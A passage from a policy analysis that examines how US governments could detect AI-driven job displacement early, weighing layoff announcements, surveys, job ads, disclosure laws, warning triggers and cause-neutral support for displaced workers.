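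Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find business formation rose 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI is most useful for starting a firm or doing the work. These studies count registrations, applications and start-ups, many of which may never lead to a paid job. In the model's gradual case, payroll data would first show displacement in the hiring of beginners within exposed occupations. Economists have found declines there, but a slump in graduate hiring would also appear there.

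## Can layoff announcements, job advertisements and company reports serve as early signals?

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the cuts, up from 1,265 in October (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

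These figures came out on 3 December, about a month before the JOLTS data for the same period. Several other sources are as fast, and some collect information about AI directly, which no official jobs series does. But most depend on what companies choose to disclose.

| Source | What it records | Who reports it | When it appears | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's count | Job cuts that companies announce | Companies, in public | Days after the month ends | Companies choose which reasons to give |
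| Census business survey | Whether firms use AI and whether it changed their staffing | Firms, in confidence | Within a month | Few firms reply, and it counts firms, not jobs |
| Job advertisements | Posts that employers want to fill | Employers, through job sites | Within days | No record of why advertisements fall |
| AI usage records | Tasks that people give to AI | AI companies | Irregularly | Each company sees only its own customers |
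| Online discussion | How much people write about AI | Journalists and forum users | Within days | Attention can rise without any job changing |
| Mass-layoff notices | Large layoffs that employers plan | Employers, by law | Usually 60 or 90 days before the layoffs | Employers gain nothing by naming AI |

### Announced cuts and completed layoffs

Layoff announcements describe planned cuts, which can be spread over several years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and gave AI as one of the reasons. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, accounted for 15,790 of the month's announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. This single plan therefore probably explains much of the November increase, and possibly much of the total attributed to AI.

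Some announced cuts never become layoffs. Suppose a company with 50,000 staff says it will cut 10,000 jobs over four years, and 6 percent of its staff leave every year. About 3,000 people leave in the first year, more than the 2,500 the plan requires, so the company can reach its target by not replacing them. A count of announced cuts would include all 10,000 in one month, while JOLTS would never record a layoff. The cuts would still displace people whom the company would otherwise have hired.

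The total number of cuts attributed to AI is also small compared with ordinary layoffs. The JOLTS layoff rate for October was about 1 percent of roughly 160 million payroll jobs, or about 1.6 million layoffs in a month. The cuts attributed to AI in November equal about 1.3 percent of that number, and the year's monthly average of about 12,900 equals 0.8 percent. The true share could be higher, because small firms rarely announce layoffs, or lower, because some announced cuts will take years or never happen.

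Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 5 to 21 percent, partly because the total fell from 1.17 million to 692,510. If the total had not fallen, AI's share would have been 12 percent. Announced cuts fell most steeply in government, by 92 percent, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

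### Why companies overstate or hide AI's role

A company can present itself to investors as modern and efficient if it attributes layoffs to AI, but not if it admits to falling sales or to hiring too many people in 2021. Nobody checks the stated reason, so companies risk little by exaggerating AI's role. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), a statement from his office, Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman from Nevada, accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out" but gives no examples.

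Other companies have reason to keep quiet. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, which summarises a WIRED magazine article, notes that a company risks its reputation by saying it has replaced people with software. The company may also need its remaining staff to cooperate with the new system, and they are less likely to do so if they expect to be replaced next.

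Because these incentives pull in opposite directions, scaling Challenger's AI figure up or down won't correct it. The balance between them can also shift. If investors start rewarding companies for AI-related cuts, the count will rise even if employers are replacing no more people than before. Consumer-goods makers and insurers, including Allstate, contributed to November's rise alongside technology companies. Displacement may be spreading to new industries, or employers in more industries may simply be citing AI as the reason for cuts.

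Challenger benefits from the publicity that a large count brings, but it has no obvious reason to favour one cause over another. Its count is most useful for identifying companies to investigate. Researchers could later check whether a company that blamed AI had fewer people doing the work it said it would automate.

### What firms tell the Census Bureau

Companies have less reason to exaggerate in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, because their individual answers stay confidential. Every two weeks the bureau surveys one of several panels, each with about 200,000 firms. Only 10 to 15 percent reply, according to Goldschlag, but that is still 20,000 to 30,000 firms.

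More than 95 percent of firms report that AI has not changed their employment, and the rest are split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that use AI, 44 percent use it to help workers with their tasks, 10 percent use it to replace tasks, and 11 percent say it has created new ones. Of the firms that have automated tasks, 71 percent report automating only a small number.

The survey is good evidence that few firms thought AI had changed their staffing, but the even split between firms reporting increases and firms reporting decreases does not mean that the job gains and losses cancel out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms say AI increased their employment and 20 say it reduced it. If the first 20 each added two jobs and the other 20 each cut 50, the survey would still show an even split, although the firms had lost 960 jobs overall.

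A change in the survey's wording can also easily be mistaken for a change in the economy. Until November 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services". The share that said yes rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to about 10 percent in September 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", which also covers a factory that uses AI only for marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to 17 percent. At the earlier pace of roughly three points a year, that increase would have taken more than two years.

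By February 2026 measured AI use was 18 percent, up only one point in the three months after the question changed. Anyone comparing AI use with employment needs to treat the old and new questions as separate series. Otherwise, AI adoption would seem to have surged during a weak winter for hiring.

Definitions vary even more between surveys. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent. The highest figure is for American firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives in four countries, which counts robots and autonomous vehicles as AI, as well as language models. About nine in ten firms in that survey reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but only about four in ten expected none over the next three. Executives' expectations could give earlier warning than their reports of past effects, although managers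 often misjudge how quickly they will change their business.

### Job advertisements and records of AI use

Among sources that update quickly, job advertisements are the best suited to detecting a hiring freeze. If firms cancelled a graduate intake, the advertisements could disappear within weeks, while payroll data might not show the loss until months later. Advertisements also name the occupation and often the experience required, so researchers can separate junior from senior jobs.

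Employers post job advertisements to attract applicants, so the number of advertisements is an imperfect measure of hiring. One advertisement may cover fifty identical jobs. A company may leave an advertisement up after it has stopped hiring, or fill a job through a personal contact without advertising at all. Job sites also gain and lose customers, so the number of advertisements on one site can fall even if total hiring has not.

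Even an accurate count does not show the cause. Job advertisements began to fall months before ChatGPT's release. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, attribute the start of that fall to rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies.

Records of AI use could help show whether AI caused a change in hiring, because they show which tasks people hand over to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published analyses of conversations with their models. Anthropic's first analysis found that software development and writing made up about half of all use, and that in 36 percent of occupations people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. If use in an occupation rose sharply and advertisements for junior posts then fell, AI would be a more plausible cause than if use had stayed flat.

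A log of someone's conversation with an AI doesn't show whether the user's employer later needed fewer people. AI companies also have a commercial interest in how useful or threatening their products appear, and they can stop publishing this data at any time.

Spending records come closer to showing that businesses substitute AI for labour. Ramp, an expense management company, reports that the share of its business customers paying for AI rose from 26 percent in January 2025 to 48 percent in February 2026. Using Ramp's data, Stevens found that businesses that relied heavily on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork spent less there as they spent more on AI. These data are valuable because employer surveys mostly miss freelancers. However, Ramp's customers aren't typical of American businesses, and a firm might have shifted its spending for reasons other than replacing people.

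### Does online discussion predict changes in employment?

Cao and colleagues report that the amount of online discussion about language models predicts labour-market changes one to seven months ahead. They used news articles and Reddit posts, sorted by the occupations of the people using the models. They compared the amount of discussion with four outcomes in 13 occupational groups: job advertisements, the balance between people starting and leaving jobs, how long people stayed in a job, and how long they went between jobs. Data on the last three came from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles.

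The range of one to seven months comes from a method called a Granger test. It compares two models of, for example, job advertisements in computing. One uses only past advertisements, while the other adds past discussion:

advertisements this month = a + b × past advertisements + c × past discussion + error

If the second model fits significantly better, discussion is said to "Granger-cause" advertisements. Despite the name, this means only that discussion helps predict advertisements. Both could be responding to something else, such as news of layoffs at technology companies.

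The main analysis covers only 25 months, from June 2022 to June 2024. A model with seven months of past values for each series has 15 coefficients to estimate, which is enough to fit so few months well by chance. The analysis could also involve as many as 728 tests, across 13 occupational groups, two sources of discussion, four outcomes and seven possible delays. If discussion had no predictive value, about 36 of them would still be significant at the 5 percent level.

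Cao and colleagues also tested their models on unseen data. They fitted each model to ten months of data, forecast a later month, then moved the window forward and repeated. Adding Reddit discussion improved forecasts of job advertisements one month ahead in eight of the 13 groups. Adding news articles helped mainly with forecasts three months ahead, in four groups.

They tried this only for one and three months ahead, so the longer delays of up to seven months were not tested this way. Ten months is very little data for fitting a model, and the study period leaves at most about 15 months to forecast. All of these months fall in a single episode, when discussion of AI surged while hiring cooled from its post-pandemic peak. Many unrelated series that rose or fell steadily over those months might have passed the same test.

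The paper is also inconsistent about timing. In one place it lists education among the occupations where job advertisements respond to Reddit discussion after about seven months, but elsewhere it reports a response within one month. Discussion could also precede a rise in hiring, so even if it improves forecasts, it may not signal job losses.

The conclusion that online discussion is a "reliable" leading indicator is therefore premature. A convincing test would be to fix the model in advance and use it to forecast 2025 and 2026. Even if the model passed, predicting job advertisements a month ahead would be of limited use to a government, because the advertisements are available within days.

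### What AI hiring indexes can show

The OECD's AI observatory publishes another widely quoted indicator, an AI hiring index that uses LinkedIn data. It measures how much faster the hiring of people with AI skills is growing than hiring in general. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* that such an index cannot show displacement, however much data researchers collect.

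The observatory publishes the comparison but not the two hiring counts behind it, so the same index value can occur in a boom or a slump. The index is about 6 if AI hiring rises 10 percent and all hiring rises 4 percent, but also if AI hiring falls 2 percent and all hiring falls 8 percent. In the second case employment would probably be weak, so a high index would go with poor job growth even if AI had displaced nobody.

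Publishing both counts would remove this ambiguity, but a shock such as a rise in interest rates can still reduce AI hiring and total employment without either causing the other.

Bertamini and colleagues also compared the index with employment growth in 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. Employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower where the index was one standard deviation higher. The result depended heavily on two or three countries, and the study could reliably have detected only an effect 1.8 to 4.5 times as large. In newer data that run to 2025, the relationship disappeared when they left out 2021, when European statisticians redesigned their labour survey.

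The index is also inconsistent between versions. Bertamini and colleagues compared two versions, downloaded at different times, that overlapped for 208 combinations of country and year. In at least 81 of these, the index was positive in one version and negative in the other, and they found no published explanation.

### Laws that require companies to report

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI when they plan a mass layoff. A US federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, requires employers to give advance warning of large layoffs, and several states have stricter versions. In March 2025, New York's labour department added a box to its form for employers to tick if the layoffs involve "technological innovation or automation". Employers that tick it must specify whether the technology is AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State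 to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are*.

More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026). In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice that cited AI.

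Employers attributed about 5 percent of the job cuts they announced nationally in the first eleven months of 2025 to AI. If the same share of the 160 companies had ticked the box, seven or eight would have done so. AI may not have caused any of these layoffs, but either some companies exaggerate its role in public or some leave it off the form.

Employers can easily leave the automation box on New York's layoff notice form unticked, even when AI contributed to the layoffs. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that the state never changed the underlying law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer the question. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. An unticked box is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part.

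Other laws and bills use different tests for whether AI was responsible:

| Measure | What employers report | Required link to AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | A ticked box, then the technology | Not clearly defined | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut layoff notices | Whether AI or other technology was involved | Layoffs "related to" its use | In force since October 2026 |
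| California layoff notices (SB 951) | The job functions that employers will automate | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York annual reports | Estimates of staff displaced or hired and of changes in hours | Employer's own estimate | Passed by the legislature in June |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, unfilled posts, hiring and retraining | Layoffs "largely due to AI" | Introduced in both chambers |

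Suppose a company lays off 100 people, 30 because software has taken over their work and 70 because the company lost a contract. It would have to mention AI in Connecticut and perhaps in California, but probably not under the federal bill if officials judged the layoff as a whole. Because these rules differ, adding up figures from different states would mean little.

Earlier drafts of California's law would have made companies notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The final law applies only to layoffs, relocations and closures already large enough to require a notice, because it left the size thresholds unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The state must publish a summary every quarter and report on AI's effect on hiring by January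 2028.

New York's annual reports would cover far more employers. The bill applies to businesses with more than 50 employees and to every publicly traded company operating in the state, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. The National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, and that the first reports would be due in March 2027. Annual reports would arrive too late to give early warning, but they could help to check faster sources.

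The federal bill would be quicker. Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Josh Hawley announced it in November 2025, and Horsford and two colleagues introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella lists it among the bills before Congress in December. It would cover federal agencies, publicly traded companies and some private ones, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. They would report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to CIO Dive, so the department would learn of a layoff between one and four months after it happened. It would then need time to compile the figures.

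The federal bill would also require reports of the number of posts left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. New York's annual reports, as proposed earlier in 2026, would cover these posts too, according to The National Law Review. Unfilled posts matter because the payroll studies trace young workers' losses mostly to reduced hiring. But their number is the hardest figure for a company to supply, since it depends on how many people the company would have hired without AI.

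### Can an employer say which jobs were lost to AI?

An employer can sometimes tell how many jobs AI has displaced. If an insurer installs software that processes claims and closes the 40-person unit that used to process them, the software has displaced 40 jobs, at least at that company.

In most cases, the cause of a layoff is less clear. Suppose AI saves 100 analysts a tenth of their time. While business is good, their employer lets them use the time for better research and lays nobody off. Sales then fall, and it cuts ten analysts because it can now manage without them. It would have kept all 100 if sales had held up, or if it had not had AI, because it would then have needed them all for the recovery. The layoffs needed both causes, so an employer filling in a form can't correctly say whether they were "largely due to AI".

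Employers may also not recognise losses that AI causes indirectly, for example when a competitor's AI service takes their customers.

Goldschlag expects effects to become harder to attribute to AI over time. A firm that adopts AI usually also reorganises its work and buys other equipment, and after a few years its managers can no longer separate AI's effects from those of the other changes. Employers' assessments are therefore most useful now, while they can still compare the new arrangement with the old. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six federal bills, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

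Employers can describe what changed more reliably than why it changed. They know which tasks a system has taken over, when it started and how many people did that work before and after. California's requirement that employers list the functions they will automate covers some of this information, and researchers could compare the lists with the companies' later job advertisements. If a company said it was automating invoice processing but kept advertising for invoice clerks, its explanation would look doubtful.

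## What would an early warning need in order to guide policy?

A warning of AI displacement is early enough if it leaves a government time to choose and deliver a response before most of the harm happens. Unemployment benefits can reach people within weeks, while a new degree course produces its first graduates years after a college plans it. Policies also differ in how much a government needs to know about the cause. People who have lost their jobs need income whatever the reason, but a college deciding whether to shrink its accounting course needs to know whether the fall in junior accounting jobs will last.

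### How long each response takes

Every state has unemployment insurance, which usually pays benefits for up to about half a year. When a state's unemployment is high enough, a standing programme automatically adds 13 to 20 weeks. Longer extensions need an act of Congress. In 2008 Congress passed one at the end of June, about half a year after the recession began.

Retraining takes longer to organise. The main American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the programme's first six years. A later fund for communities hurt by the North American free-trade agreement took more than three years to start paying out. From 2009, the main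 programme supported up to two and a half years of training. Some workers' benefits ran out before their courses ended, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

Education is slower still, since a student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030.

The table uses invented but plausible timings, in months. Detection takes four months in each case, one for the data to appear and three to confirm that the change is not a blip.

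| Response | Detecting | Deciding | Delivering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic benefit extension | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Benefit extension that needs a new law | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| New retraining programme, until the first people finish | 4 | 6 | 24 | 34 |
| New degree course, until the first students graduate | 4 | 12 | 48 | 64 |

If job losses built up evenly over four years, about a tenth would have happened before the automatic extension took effect and a quarter before the legislated one. About 70 percent would have happened before the first retrained workers finished, and all of them before the first students graduated. Better data could shorten only the delays in the first column. For education, even a perfect monthly indicator would come too late, so colleges have to rely on forecasts or on courses that prepare students for several occupations.

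In December 2026, the think tank SCSP published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force it ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The report recommends 19 measures for governments, employers and others to design or put in place within 12 to 24 months (EconoTimes, *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, 2026). That would be enough time to reform benefits, but probably not to retrain many people. In July, more than 200 economists also urged early preparation and warned against improvising institutions in the middle of the change (Wilson, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026).

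### The costs of acting wrongly and acting late

A needless extension of unemployment benefits is fairly cheap, because only people who are out of work can claim it. Needless retraining costs more, and economists disagree about how much. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, which Leibenluft describes, put the net cost to society of Trade Adjustment Assistance at $53,802 per participant over four years. The economist Benjamin Hyman, who followed workers for longer, found that trainees gave up about $10,000 of income while enrolled but earned $50,000 more over ten years.

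Mistakes in education are the hardest to reverse. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Demand for radiologists has since grown, so medical schools would have created a shortage if they had followed his advice.

Acting late can also do harm. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Yet between 2004 and 2006 Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes two opposing risks, that governments may be unprepared for disruption and that a shortage of skilled people may slow AI adoption.

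A simple rule can weigh these costs. Let p be the chance that a warning is right, B the harm that timely action prevents if displacement is real, and C the money it wastes if displacement is not. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a benefit extension would prevent $4 billion of harm if the warning is right and waste $1 billion if it is wrong. The government should then extend benefits if the warning has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If retraining would prevent $3 billion of harm or waste $3 billion, the threshold is 50 percent. If moving university places between subjects would prevent $2 billion of harm or waste $8 billion, it is 80 percent. Because these thresholds differ, a single alarm should not trigger every policy.

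### How a trigger works

The best-known trigger in labour-market policy is the Sahm rule. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 to start sending households money early in a recession without waiting for Congress. The rule signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. If the lowest average was 3.6 percent, the rule would trigger at 4.1 percent.

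The three-month average keeps a single odd survey month from triggering the rule, but it also delays the signal somewhat. The 0.5-point threshold is a compromise, since a lower one would detect recessions sooner but raise more false alarms. Economists can judge that compromise because they have about a dozen post-war recessions to test it on. On past data, the rule detects every recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start. It was also triggered in July 2024, but no recession followed. The labour force had been growing quickly, so unemployment rose partly because more people were looking for work.

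A policy trigger based on the unemployment rate would detect AI displacement poorly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. In the earlier example of a cancelled graduate intake, 100,000 missing jobs raised the unemployment rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

A trigger based on hiring could use the same three-month averaging, but it would have no comparable record, because there is no past episode of AI displacement that economists agree on. Economists could estimate its false-alarm rate by applying it to data from before late 2022, when generative AI could not have caused a drop in hiring. To estimate how often it catches real displacement, they could delete a known number of young workers from old records and check whether the trigger goes off.

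### How often would a warning be right?

Even a fairly accurate indicator of AI displacement gives mostly false alarms when displacement is rare. Suppose officials check 1,000 combinations of occupation and year, and AI is displacing workers in 50 of them. Their indicator detects 80 percent of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. It gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 30 percent of its warnings are correct.

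Officials could instead require two indicators to agree. The table assumes that every indicator has the same error rates.

| Rule for giving a warning | Real cases caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Either of two, with unrelated errors | 48 | 181 | 21% |
| Both of two, with unrelated errors | 32 | 10 | 77% |
| Both of two, with half of false alarms shared | 32 | 48 | 40% |
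| Any two of three, with unrelated errors | 45 | 27 | 63% |

Requiring both indicators cuts false alarms by nine-tenths, but it raises missed cases from 10 to 18 and makes officials wait for the slower one. With the invented costs above, a single indicator would justify extending benefits but not retraining. Two indicators with unrelated errors would justify retraining, but not quite the change in university places.

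Using two indicators improves a warning much less if the same event can cause a false alarm in both. A slump in graduate hiring, for example, could do this in the existing datasets on young workers. Adding a third dataset of the same kind would make officials more confident without making the warning much more reliable.

The results also depend heavily on how common displacement is. If AI were displacing workers in 200 of the 1,000 cases instead of 50, a warning from the single indicator would be right 67 percent of the time. The same reading should therefore be stronger evidence of displacement as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

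### A combination of three indicators

The following design combines the evidence on young workers with proposals from Goldschlag and from Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher who wrote *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). No agency runs such a system, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Indicator | What it guards against | What can still fool it |
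|---|---|---|
| Hiring by age and occupation | Missing a hiring freeze that causes no layoffs | A slump in graduate hiring |
| Measured AI use in the same jobs | Blaming AI for losses in jobs where it does little work | AI that does the work without any employee using it |
| Worker flows: hires, layoffs, resignations and next jobs | Counting people as displaced when they have moved to new firms or better jobs | Slow records, and people who work for themselves |

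The hiring indicator would come first. It would compare the latest three months with the same months of earlier years, so that a missing summer intake stood out. It would also compare each occupation with others that employ a similar share of graduates but use AI less. The system should track older workers too. Research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, cited in The Argument, found that when telephone companies automated their exchanges, young people entered other professions, but the operators who lost their jobs suffered.

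Data on worker flows would then show whether jobs were disappearing and what happened to the workers. If young bookkeepers were leaving for better-paid work at start-ups, the fall in bookkeeping jobs would need no response. Data on AI use would help establish the cause. If AI is responsible, its use in an occupation should normally rise before hiring there falls.

Each stage could trigger a different response. A fall in youth hiring alone would justify cheap measures that are useful in any case. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes the proposals of Rachel Lipson, who wants policies for early-career workers even if the AI shock turns out to be limited. Confirmation from worker flows would justify longer income support and more retraining. Only changes that assume the jobs will not return would need all three indicators.

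Past data can partly test a warning threshold. Meng and Chen's results for earlier decades suggest that a threshold of a 10 percent relative loss of employment among young workers in exposed industries would have produced few false alarms in normal times but at least two in recessions. Hiring fluctuates more than employment, so a hiring indicator would need its own threshold.

The AI-use indicator would have prevented both recession alarms only because generative AI did not exist then, so the result shows little about how well the indicator would work now. A harder test would be to run the system today on graduate occupations where people rarely use AI. If hiring alarms were just as frequent there, AI would be an unlikely explanation for the alarms elsewhere.

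### What the government is building

The federal government has begun several projects that could supply parts of such a system, mostly the measurement of AI use.

| Project | What it would add | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI questions in the American Time Use Survey | Which tasks people use AI for, alongside a 24-hour diary | Planned for January 2027; awaiting budget-office clearance in July 2026 |
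| Labor Department agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others | How businesses use AI and where companies expect adoption to go | Signed by summer 2026, with a promise to publish the findings |
| AI Workforce Research Hub | Regular analysis of AI adoption, displacement and wages | Near completion in April 2026, according to an official; still a plan in August |
| Congress's instruction to the Bureau of Labor Statistics | An evaluation of AI's effects, including job losses | Part of the explanatory statement for the 2026 budget law |
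| Federal Reserve data task force | Faster sources of economic data | Launched in summer 2026 |

The time-use survey will run for two years, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The bureau normally publishes a year's results in the middle of the following year, so the first results would appear around mid-2028. That is too slow for a warning, but the diaries could show whether exposure scores match what people do with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) could be among the first checked this way.

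In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the government lacks the data it needs and described the company agreements. These agreements could provide the AI-use indicator much sooner than a survey could, but as he described them, they cover companies' use of AI, not whom those companies hire.

Congress's instruction only "encourages" the bureau to evaluate AI's impact and sets no deadline. Nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026) quoted it in a March letter to the statistical agencies. A House committee has since advanced the AWARE Act, which would require the bureau to compile statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. Two senators were still pressing for better data in late July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s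 workforce impacts* (2026).

### Competing plans for better data

Goldschlag and Manning want to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file for unemployment insurance. The records cover nearly all employees, so they could then show the hiring of young people in a single occupation, which the household survey cannot. Washington state already requires employers to report occupations. As an alternative, Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from the job titles people write on their tax returns.

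Goldschlag puts the delay in these records at about three quarters, which is longer than Beech's estimate. He would shorten it by using the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. In the case of the cancelled graduate intake, the directory could show the missing June hires in July or August instead of December. The directory would need to be linked to the wage records to show which occupations had lost those hires.

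Goldschlag and Manning disagree about whether to expand JOLTS. The senators want it to collect the occupations of people who are hired or leave, and how many hires and layoffs result from AI. Goldschlag rejects the first request but supports a version of the second. Manning would not change the survey, because only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month and a longer form could lead more of them to stop responding.

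Manning has the better case on the counts of AI-related layoffs, since employers often cannot tell which jobs they cut because of AI. Asking firms only whether they use AI would burden them less and would let researchers compare hiring at firms that do and don't. Goldschlag proposes making that comparison without new questions, by linking the Census Bureau's business surveys to the wage records. Beech points out that the bureau holds both datasets but has not linked them.

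Manning would also add three questions to the monthly household survey: whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. ITIF supports surveying workers as well as firms because employees often start using AI before their employer formally adopts it. The answers would arrive quickly, but Manning accepts that the sample is too small for many occupations. He also proposes adding AI questions to a survey that will follow a new group of young Americans from 2027. That survey could show how early use of AI affects careers, though only after several years.

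Equitable Growth, the think tank that published both Beech and Leibenluft, has put less emphasis on any one survey. Beech's brief describes the gaps in the data and leaves detailed recommendations to two later briefs. Leibenluft also wants better data, but only to supplement fast help that is open to most displaced workers. That order of priorities seems right, because better wage records would improve almost every study of AI and jobs but will take years to build and, as Manning stresses, will not establish the cause on their own.

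### Privacy, control and trust

A system that combined tax returns, job histories and AI use would contain detailed information about millions of people. Goldschlag proposes to match the data inside the statistical agencies, under laws that restrict it to statistical use. Agencies also withhold figures that could identify a respondent, which limits how specific a public warning can be. About 28 percent of the state-level figures in the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey are missing for this reason. Using the new-hire directory also raises a question of consent, because Congress created it to help collect child support and limited its other uses.

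Companies control much of the data on AI use. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, warns that some of the most cited rely only on data from AI companies. A government that tied payments to such data would need fixed definitions, the right to audit the figures and a replacement source in case a company stopped sharing its data. It would be safer to base payments on public records and use company data only to investigate why hiring has fallen.

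Adding questions to public surveys costs money, and if Congress doesn't provide it, agencies may have to shrink the samples of surveys that have already become less precise. Wage records avoid the sampling problem, but states need money to update their systems, and employers have to match their job titles to official occupations. Manning suggests federal funding and common standards, and a House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends developing such standards.

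Public trust in a statistic matters more when the statistic triggers spending. In 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging the jobs data. Economists of different political views warned that this kind of interference could undermine confidence in the figures. Sonderling has said that many people no longer trust the bureau, but he blames their distrust on a large downward revision to job growth. In 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the bureau, as its new commissioner.

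A published formula would make it harder for officials to manipulate a warning and would let the public check it. The formula would also need a rule for data revisions. For example, if revised data no longer supported a warning, the government could end new payments without reclaiming those it had already made.

### Help that does not depend on the cause

Trade Adjustment Assistance shows what can go wrong when workers have to prove why they lost their jobs. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years, after the Reagan administration became stricter. Whether similar workers got help also depended on which investigator read their file. Some investigators approved far more applications from the same industry than others did, and Hyman could measure the effects of retraining only because of this variation.

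AI would be harder to identify as the cause of a job loss than imports, because it affects many industries and often acts together with other causes. The Argument therefore favours strengthening unemployment insurance, which already responds to job losses of any kind. If AI displaces nobody, the spending does not rise. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also describes stronger social insurance as one of the most effective ways to ease job changes. Leibenluft adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who lost a job to AI much more help than a low-paid worker who lost one for another reason.

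Targeted help has some advantages. Job losses from trade did unusual damage to some places, and in the 2004 election voters punished the governing party more for those losses where more workers had been refused assistance. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptive measures because AI's effects will be uneven. But a policy can target workers by need rather than by the cause of their job loss. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance, which replaced part of the lost pay when workers over 50 took a lower-paid job. Hyman and two colleagues found that it raised cumulative earnings by $18,000 over four years and more than paid for itself. A government could offer the same insurance to anyone who loses a job.

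Unemployment insurance, however, will exclude millions of workers whom AI may affect, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* questions whether the system could cope with widespread job losses. Unemployment insurance also does little for graduates who never get a first job, the group most at risk from a hiring freeze.

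Congress could close part of that gap with a separate trigger. If hiring of people under 26 fell far enough for three months, the government could pay an allowance to first-time jobseekers or subsidise employers who took them on. Neither payment would depend on whether AI, interest rates or a glut of graduates had caused the fall. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* also argues that uncertainty about AI is no reason to delay help.

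The cause still matters for policies that assume a permanent change. If high interest rates have stopped firms from hiring junior accountants, the jobs may return when rates fall, and an allowance would support graduates while they wait. If AI now does the work, graduates would be better off training for something else.
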